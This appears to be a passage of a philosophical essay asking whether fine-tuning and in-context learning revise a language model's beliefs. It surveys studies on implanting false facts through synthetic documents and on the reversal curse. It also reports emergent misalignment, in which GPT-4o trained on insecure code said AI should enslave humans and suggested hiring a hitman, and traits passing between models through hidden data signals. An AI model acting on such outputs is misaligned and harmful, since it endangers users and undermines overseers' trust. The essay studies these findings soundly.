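The theorem cannot be evidence of learning, because it holds even for a network with random weights or a prompt that contains nothing to learn. Dherin and colleagues show that if we add the context one token at a time, the successive patches have the form of gradient descent steps, but they acknowledge that this form is easy to obtain. Any change W → W + G is a gradient descent step with step size h on the loss −trace(GᵀW)/h, whose gradient is −G/h. More informatively, when they trained a transformer on regression problems, its implicit patches pointed in much the same direction as the updates from real training on the same examples. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely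 many patches would give the same output, and that the existence of one does not show that the model runs the corresponding learning algorithm.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Some models do train while they are in use. In test-time training, the program updates a set of fast weights as it reads. After each token or group of tokens, it calculates a loss on what it has just read and takes a step

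W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1}).

In test-time training, a model updates its weights on the context, then uses the new weights on the text that follows. One version, described in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, uses the same next-token prediction loss as pretraining.

On our first problem, fast weights that start at (0, 0) change to (2, 0) after the first example and (2, −1) after the second, so they predict 5 for the query. Linear attention also predicts 5, and von Oswald and colleagues mention an earlier proof that linear attention is equivalent to one kind of fast weights. But with fast weights, (2, −1) is actually stored in the computer's memory, so the program can answer any later query without the examples.

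Discarding the examples loses information. In the second problem, the weights are (2, 0) after the first example and (1, −1) after the second. They now predict 1 for the input (1, 0), although the target was 2 and nothing in the second example contradicted that. A context would still contain the first example word for word. If a user announced that the second example was a misprint, a model with both in its context could disregard it, but the fast weights (1, −1) contain no separate record of what each example contributed. Helton requires that a believer be able to revise a belief in response to evidence, and a change like this one, in which the prediction goes from 2 to 1, is hardly a response to evidence.

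A transformer can also learn from context while all its parameters stay fixed. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) describes one that makes a prediction in every round from the advice of several experts. It stores its estimates of the experts' reliability in a single list of activations, which it updates after each outcome and carries over to the next round. These estimates are called weights in the mathematics of the problem, but in the transformer they are part of the state. If we classify numbers by whether the running system changes them, fast weights belong with this list of activations and not with the frozen parameters.

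### Effect, role and reach

If context and weights are equivalent, we might be tempted to conclude that a context stores beliefs the way weights supposedly do, or that weights are only a frozen context.

In terms of machine tables, the equivalence is quite narrow. The model's row for a long context ending in the token x is the same as the patched model's row for x alone. The theorem doesn't establish whether any other rows match. Similarly, two people who would give the same answer to one question don't necessarily have the same beliefs.

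Suppose a user tells a model that France moved its capital to Lyon. One patch reproduces the effect of this news when the user asks for the capital, and another does so when she asks where the president works. A standing belief about the capital should be a single state that combines with either question to produce an answer, but each patch fits only one query. The sentence about Lyon, together with the keys and values the program has saved for it, is a better candidate, because it stays in place when the conversation changes topic and affects the answers to many later questions. It would do both even if the theorem were false.

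The linear case better supports the idea that learning from a context produces something like a belief. The weights (2, −1) are a single state that combines with every query. If larger transformers also form such a summary, as the probes of Akyürek and colleagues suggest for regression, it could serve as a standing belief for as long as the context lasts. But it would be in the activations, which Chalmers reserved for active attitudes. His division would then need another category for what a model has learned in a conversation but is not currently using.

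The theorem gives less support to the proposal that weights are frozen context. It shows how to convert a context into a change of weights, but not how to convert a set of weights into a context. A context also has an effect only because of the weights that process it, so the weights that enable a model to learn from examples cannot be just more examples. If we gave a network with random weights an entire training corpus as a prompt, a weight patch would exist for every token, but the network would still produce nonsense.

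The effect of a particular context can be written into the weights, but it takes more than one of these patches. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), strong models edit the weights of a small one by hand. An editor such as Claude Fable 5.1 receives sixteen examples of a task, such as giving the capital of a country, and has to make the small model do the task without examples. Before editing, the small model got at most 3 percent right without examples and 89 percent with them in its prompt. In the runs that Fable 5.1 finished, the edited model got 88 percent right without examples. A script that applied one fixed rank-one patch, based on the formula of Dherin and colleagues, reached only 13 percent.

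A fixed edit can work because part of the effect of examples is nearly the same for every query. Earlier research had found that examples shift the activations at the last token in a roughly constant direction, called a task vector. In 89 of the 138 runs that Skianis and Likas analysed, the editor's main strategy was to write this vector into the weights, although the experimenters had not told any of the editors that such vectors exist. Dherin and colleagues likewise found that, in a one-layer transformer trained on regression, a single patch fitted to many queries could approximate the effect of a context on new queries.

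The edits generalized less well than the examples they replaced. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompts as questions and answers, accuracy after Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13 percent, while the unedited model with examples still got 89 percent right. Many edits work only in the format the editor was shown. In a further test, an editor aiming to cover four wordings raised average accuracy across them from 32 to 78 percent, so the narrowness comes largely from the editor's target. Still, a model that gives the right capital only after the word "Input" has at best a small part of the dispositions that go with believing the answer, and the examples in context produced more of those dispositions than the edits did.

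Persistence and reach can therefore come apart from each other, and from the question of whether something is a weight:

| What carries the information | How long it lasts | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit patch | It exists only in the mathematical comparison | The one query it fits |
| Sentence in the context | Until it leaves the context window | Later answers in that conversation |
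| Fast weights | Until the program resets them | Whatever the model reads before the reset |
| Frozen weights | Until a developer replaces them | Every conversation, though perhaps only in some wordings |

Goldstein and Levinstein describe activations as temporary and weights as more permanent. That is true of most models, but it depends on how people run them. An operator could put a sentence with the news about Lyon at the top of every conversation for ten years, while Cursor may replace Composer's weights this afternoon. The sentence would then outlast the weights and reach every user. Because it would still be only text in the context, the operator could delete it without changing anything else the model knows.

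## What fine-tuning changes

Cursor makes each new version of Composer by training the old version's weights further. A regular user might say that the model has learned something. That remark has three possible interpretations, which differ on what survives the update.

On the replacement view, new weights generally bring a new machine table, so fine-tuning replaces one machine with another. On the revision view, the same system continues and some of its beliefs change, as when a person learns that a shop has moved. On the larger-machine view, the weights are part of the state of a bigger automaton that takes training examples as inputs. The training rule is that automaton's machine table, and fine-tuning is an ordinary state transition.

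### A single training step

The toy model with weights 2 and −1 predicts an a or a b from the last two tokens. Its score for a after aa is the sum of the two weights, which gives a probability of 0.73. We then train the model for one step, with a learning rate of 1, on a text in which b follows aa. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is 0.73, the probability the model gave to the wrong token, a. Both weights therefore fall by 0.73, to 1.27 and −1.73.

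| Context | Probability of a before | Probability of a after |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| ba | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ab | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| bb | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The likeliest next token changes only after aa. If the program always picks the likeliest token, the update alters one answer.

On the replacement view, this change replaces the old machine as completely as drawing new weights at random would. Three rows are different and the fourth can lead to one of them, so none of the old states remains by Block and Fodor's strict criterion. A defender could relax the criterion and count very similar tables as the same machine. But a thousand small updates, each of which preserves almost everything, can turn one model into another that has almost nothing in common with it. Either the machine ends at some arbitrary point along the way, or it never ends and similarity doesn't determine whether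 two tables belong to the same machine.

The revision view fits the one altered answer well. On this view, the model has changed its belief about what follows aa and is otherwise much the same. A proponent must still explain what persists through the update, since both the weights and the table have changed. They can cite the many dispositions that the update leaves nearly intact and the development of the new weights from the old ones. The changes after ba and ab are harder to explain, because the training text was not about those contexts. If the update is a revision, these changes should follow from the new belief or be negligible.

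The larger-machine view extends the description that counts the weights as part of the state. So far, that description has only copied the weights from step to step. Now a training example z moves the machine from θ to θ − η∇loss(θ; z), here from (2, −1) to (1.27, −1.73). The model learns by moving to another state in the same table, as a person does in Putnam's account. Two sets of weights with the same outputs can therefore be different states, because their outputs may differ after the same training.

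However, the larger machine counts as the same machine through too much change. Developers could train a model until it forgot English and spoke only Finnish, and it would still be the same machine. Yet because the machine's table includes the learning rate η, halving η would produce a new larger machine under the strict criterion, even before any weight had changed. We could count η as part of the state too, but then we would need a further rule for how developers choose η. Calling an update an ordinary state change also leaves open whether it resembles learning, forgetting or a concussion, since all of these change a person's state. To find out, we have to look at how fine-tuned models behave.

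### Marks of a revised belief

Someone who revises a belief for good reasons gives more weight to a careful reporter's account than to a joke. She also revises other beliefs that depend on the one she changed, and leaves unrelated beliefs alone.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) measured whether updating one belief in a model also updates the beliefs that follow from it and leaves others unchanged. If an update makes a model accept "A viper is a vertebrate", the model should also accept "Vipers are vertebrates" and "A viper has a brain". Its answers about whether vipers are venomous or whether Chile is a country should stay the same. The tested models had only about 100 million weights and gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70 percent of the time. The updates worked much less well when the researchers made several in a row, as anyone maintaining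 a real model would have to.

It is often unclear what else a model should conclude from a new fact. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe twelve difficulties, some of which would remain even if the editing worked perfectly. Suppose we teach a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so the new fact doesn't determine what the model should say about Obama's nationality. If we teach it that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and lied about it. The right response also depends on what the model already believed, because two people with different background beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

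Most edits also lack the information a person would want before changing her mind. A typical edit pairs an input, "The Space Needle is in", with a desired output, "London", and includes no speaker or supporting evidence. A well-informed person would refuse to believe this claim, so an edit that succeeds completely may make a model less rational.

It is also unclear whose belief an edit changes, because some researchers think that a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text and has no single view of its own. Hase and his colleagues point out that if an edit fails to carry over to other contexts, the cause could be the editing method, the model's inability to keep its beliefs consistent, or the absence of any one set of beliefs to edit.

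Hofweber and colleagues call something irrational if it violates norms that apply to it, and arational if no such norms apply, as with a toaster. They argue that norms of coherence do not apply to a model that has only learned to continue text, because its training text contradicts itself and an accurate model of that text should too. On their view, fine-tuning for truthfulness can make those norms apply. An incoherent edit would therefore make a chatbot with such training irrational, but possibly not the base model it came from.

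### A low-rank update and an ideal reasoner

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a block of weights W. A low-rank update, or LoRA, leaves W alone and trains two thin blocks whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is the rank. The program trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. The second block in one of GPT-2's feed-forward stages has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so a rank-one update trains 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. The product BA still has an entry for every weight in W, so a rank-one update can change every weight in the block. ROME's edits also have rank one, but LoRA finds its change by training.

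Developers can keep B and A in a separate file, called an adapter, and switch it on for one conversation and off for the next. According to the replacement view, the old machine would return every time the adapter was switched off. This is also a problem for the revision view, since people do not normally acquire and lose beliefs so quickly and easily.

To test such an update, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right consequences. They generated a text of 204 million tokens about people and things from the database Wikidata, with 100,000 true facts. They made some facts depend on others, so that where someone studied affected which occupation that person was likely to have. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text. They also fitted a Bayesian model to it, which follows the rules of probability exactly and so shows how an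 ideal reasoner would respond to a new fact. For occupations, the ideal reasoner uses

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school), summed over schools.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of school A's graduates become film producers and 10 percent become politicians, while 10 percent of school B's graduates become producers and 60 percent become politicians. If a woman went to A with probability 0.95 and otherwise to B, she is a producer with probability 0.67 and a politician with probability about 0.13. If we then learn that she went to B with probability 0.95 and otherwise to A, the probabilities become 0.13 for producer and about 0.58 for politician, so the ideal reasoner should now guess that she is a politician.

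The researchers made 5,000 such test cases and fine-tuned the transformer with rank-one updates. An edit has no built-in strength as evidence, so they had to choose how much weight the ideal reasoner would give it. They treated the new sentence either as 1,000 observations or as just enough evidence to make it 95 percent probable.

After the update, the transformer always completed the new sentence correctly, and its accuracy on sentences about other people stayed at 91 to 92 percent. But when the new fact should have changed a second fact about the same person, the model got the second fact right only 1 percent of the time. It also did not come to accept the new sentence with "is true" added. This small model had not learned what words such as "and" and "not" mean even before the edits, so its failures of logic may be poor evidence about larger models. Still, it seems to have memorized the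 new sentence without learning what follows from it.

### Documents that take a fact for granted

Much richer training gives much better results. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and developers then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, for 24 false claims, one at a time. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they trained a rank-64 adapter on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook chapters, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with putting the claim in a persuasive prompt and with editing the weights using AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME.

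The implanted claims affected the models' work on tasks that did not mention them. A model trained on the cake documents used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. It could also account for how fast ovens wear out at that heat when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law gave different estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Prompting had similar effects, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

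Training on varied documents helped the model use the claim in indirect reasoning. When the researchers trained on paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the claim much less in indirect reasoning. Perhaps the training never led the model to infer a belief's consequences, and the varied documents already stated many of them. But the model applied the claims to programming tasks quite unlike the documents, so it had not merely memorized what they said.

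The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the implanted claim for four turns. The models trained on documents mostly kept the implanted belief, while the prompted ones often gave it up. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference in a second model trained the same way. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Like the model that ROME edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it is an in-between case of belief on Schwitzgebel's account.

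Finally, the researchers compared implanted claims with genuine knowledge inside the network. Probes trained on ordinary true and false sentences classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes found most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data and three of the five about earlier events. Their successes do not necessarily show that the model disbelieved the claims, because one feature the probes relied on responds to how ordinary a text is, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise.

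The training was less successful at preserving the models' other behavior. A model trained on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention it to someone who had only asked about careers in healthcare policy. When researchers asked such models which false claim they had recently learned, the models sometimes named the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when asked for a true one. The training had made the topic more prominent without marking it as doubtful. Adding web pages to the training data and starting each document with a special marker reduced the problem but did not remove it.

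Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a different side effect. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact had lost much of their ability to tell the difference, though their scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests had not fallen. A person who changed her mind about one fact would not also lose the ability to tell real things from fictional ones.

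To avoid training a new model for every fact, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the fact it assumed. They then gave the model prompts containing facts that were not in its training documents, and counted how often it acted on a fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9 percent for the original 8-billion-weight model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When challenged, the trained model gave up these beliefs more easily than models trained on a single fact.

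This training changed how the model treats a certain kind of sentence in its context. It did not give the model beliefs about the new facts, since the model had not seen them. This is more naturally a change of rule than of belief. Training on documents can therefore change either a model's rule or its beliefs, so we cannot choose between the replacement and revision views just by knowing that a developer has fine-tuned a model.

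### Facts that run in one direction

A model fine-tuned on a fact can fail to make even a very simple inference from it, such as reversing it. In one of the best-known examples, *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model was right 96.7 percent of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts it had learned with the name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random one when the model was given the description.

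GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, showed a similar imbalance with facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son. If the fact was in its context, however, GPT-4 could reverse it easily.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the reversal curse to the direction of training. A model that reads from left to right learns to predict B from a context that contains A, but that example doesn't directly train it to predict A from B. To address this, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact in the reversed version. Their models did far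 better on reversed questions.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the curse is not a fixed limit of left-to-right models. It describes a model with a billion weights that was trained on facts in one direction, along with sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The model answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the added sentences. The paper also proves a version of this result for a simplified one-layer transformer. If the transformer learns only that Alice's husband is Bob, and similar facts about other couples, it gives every possible wife the same score when asked for Bob's wife. With the added sentences, it gives Alice the highest score.

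This remedy is strange if we think of training as giving the model reasons. "The name of Alice is Alice" contains no information about whom Alice married, and someone who knows that Alice's husband is Bob can work out who Bob's wife is without it. Training on the sentence helps because it changes which weights gradient descent reaches.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its context or through fine-tuning. When tested on reversed facts about Berglund's invented celebrities, the model chose the right name almost every time with the whole dataset in context, and almost never after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning or the dataset in context, it scored at about chance. Fine-tuning pushed it below that level by making it more likely to choose names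 it had been trained to produce.

The difference between fine-tuning and context was smaller for a richer body of facts. The researchers built a system of 110 categories based on real ones but with invented names, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. After fine-tuning on 2,200 short articles about the system, the model did better than chance at reversing relations, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same answer. It still did better on reversals and syllogisms with the information in context, but context hardly helped with categories about which it had read only one fact.

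They also combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They gave a model the training material in context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This closed most of the gap between the two methods, and the fine-tuned model sometimes did better than the one with the material in context. Fine-tuning can therefore put the consequences of a new fact into the weights, but in these experiments it did so most reliably when a model had already written those consequences out.

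### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can unintentionally change a model's behavior on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate of these harmful answers, an effect called emergent misalignment, rose to about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a later model.

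This is a much worse failure of preservation than a stray remark about an ALS drug, but it may also be a kind of spread to consequences. In a control experiment, the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it explicitly, for example for teaching, and the broad effect did not appear. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers imply. An assistant that secretly gives its users flawed code is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would give bad advice on other subjects too. If the training texts are evidence of what kind of assistant is speaking, the model's generalization from them is fairly reasonable.

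Other findings fit this interpretation less well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answers became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. When they rewrote the training data in another format but kept the content, such as by putting bad medical advice in the form of code, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. It is hard to see why format would matter so much if the model had inferred that it was malicious. The correlation is weaker evidence, because a reasonable person also applies a lesson most readily to similar cases.

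*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that reversing the effect can depend on equally superficial features. It reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the lengths were evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The causes of the original effect are still in dispute, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists explanations based on a hidden persona, on the intention behind the data and on the training process itself.

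Emergent misalignment also bears on identity over time. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to change what a model believed about one subject. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 short programs and changed how a model treated people in general. If someone's outlook on human life changed that much in an afternoon, her friends might well say she was no longer the same person, though they would not mean it literally. On the replacement view both changes are complete, and on the larger-machine view both are ordinary, so neither view can distinguish the two cases. On the revision view, we can at least say that one model changed its mind and the other changed its character, although a change of character is not obviously a revision of beliefs.

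### Reasons and causes

A blow to the head might leave someone believing that Lyon is the capital of France. The blow would cause her belief without giving her a reason for it, whereas a newspaper report could do both. We can ask whether a training step is more like the blow or the report.

The size of a training step depends on how low a probability the model gave the text. If the next token in a training text is "Lyon" and the model gave it probability p, training pushes up the score of "Lyon" in proportion to 1 − p. When p is 0.01, the push is proportional to 0.99, whether the text comes from a government website or a comedian. An ideal reasoner would consider the source. If she gives a 1 percent chance to the claim that Lyon is the capital, and hears it from someone who is only three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false, her probability should rise to about 3 percent.

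The comparison is slightly unfair, because the source may appear in the context. A model can then learn that comedians say "Lyon" without becoming more likely to say it elsewhere. Hase and colleagues mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have helped them predict later text. But Slocum and colleagues found that citing more or less credible-looking people and institutions in their documents made little difference to what the models came to believe. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat, though it also made the documents more generic.

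The effect of repetition supports the same conclusion. With a rank-one adapter, one pass through the 40,000 documents implanted the claims weakly, while ten passes implanted them strongly. Reading the same newspaper ten times gives us no more evidence than reading it once. People also tend to believe what they hear often, but we count that as a weakness in how they form beliefs.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an even clearer case of a cause without a reason. The researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although a list of harmless numbers is no reason to adopt a worse attitude to people.

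A training step might still involve a reason. When we read a newspaper report, the connections in our brains change, and none of those changes is itself a reason for anything. The report is our reason because we understand it and would have responded differently if it had been a joke or had come from a known liar. A change in weights could likewise be the physical side of learning from evidence if it depended on the evidence in the right way. Some results suggest this kind of dependence. Training on the insecure code had a different effect when the user had asked for such code, and Slocum et al. found that claims were easier to implant if the original model already assigned them a fairly high probability.

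Hase and his co-authors doubt that a few steps of training would engage any such ability. Developers train a model on a fixed collection of texts, and nothing in that process rewards it for revising earlier beliefs well when the world changes. So there is no particular reason to expect a few more steps of the same training to make a model revise its beliefs rationally, even if it can do so when it reasons in words.

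Lampinen et al.'s method partly avoids this difficulty. The model is given the new facts in its context, where it can compare them and draw conclusions, and training then stores those conclusions in the weights. Training still adjusts the weights without checking whether the conclusions are sound. But a person who has thought something through also relies on brain processes that store her conclusion without checking it, and we do not say that she holds it for no reason.
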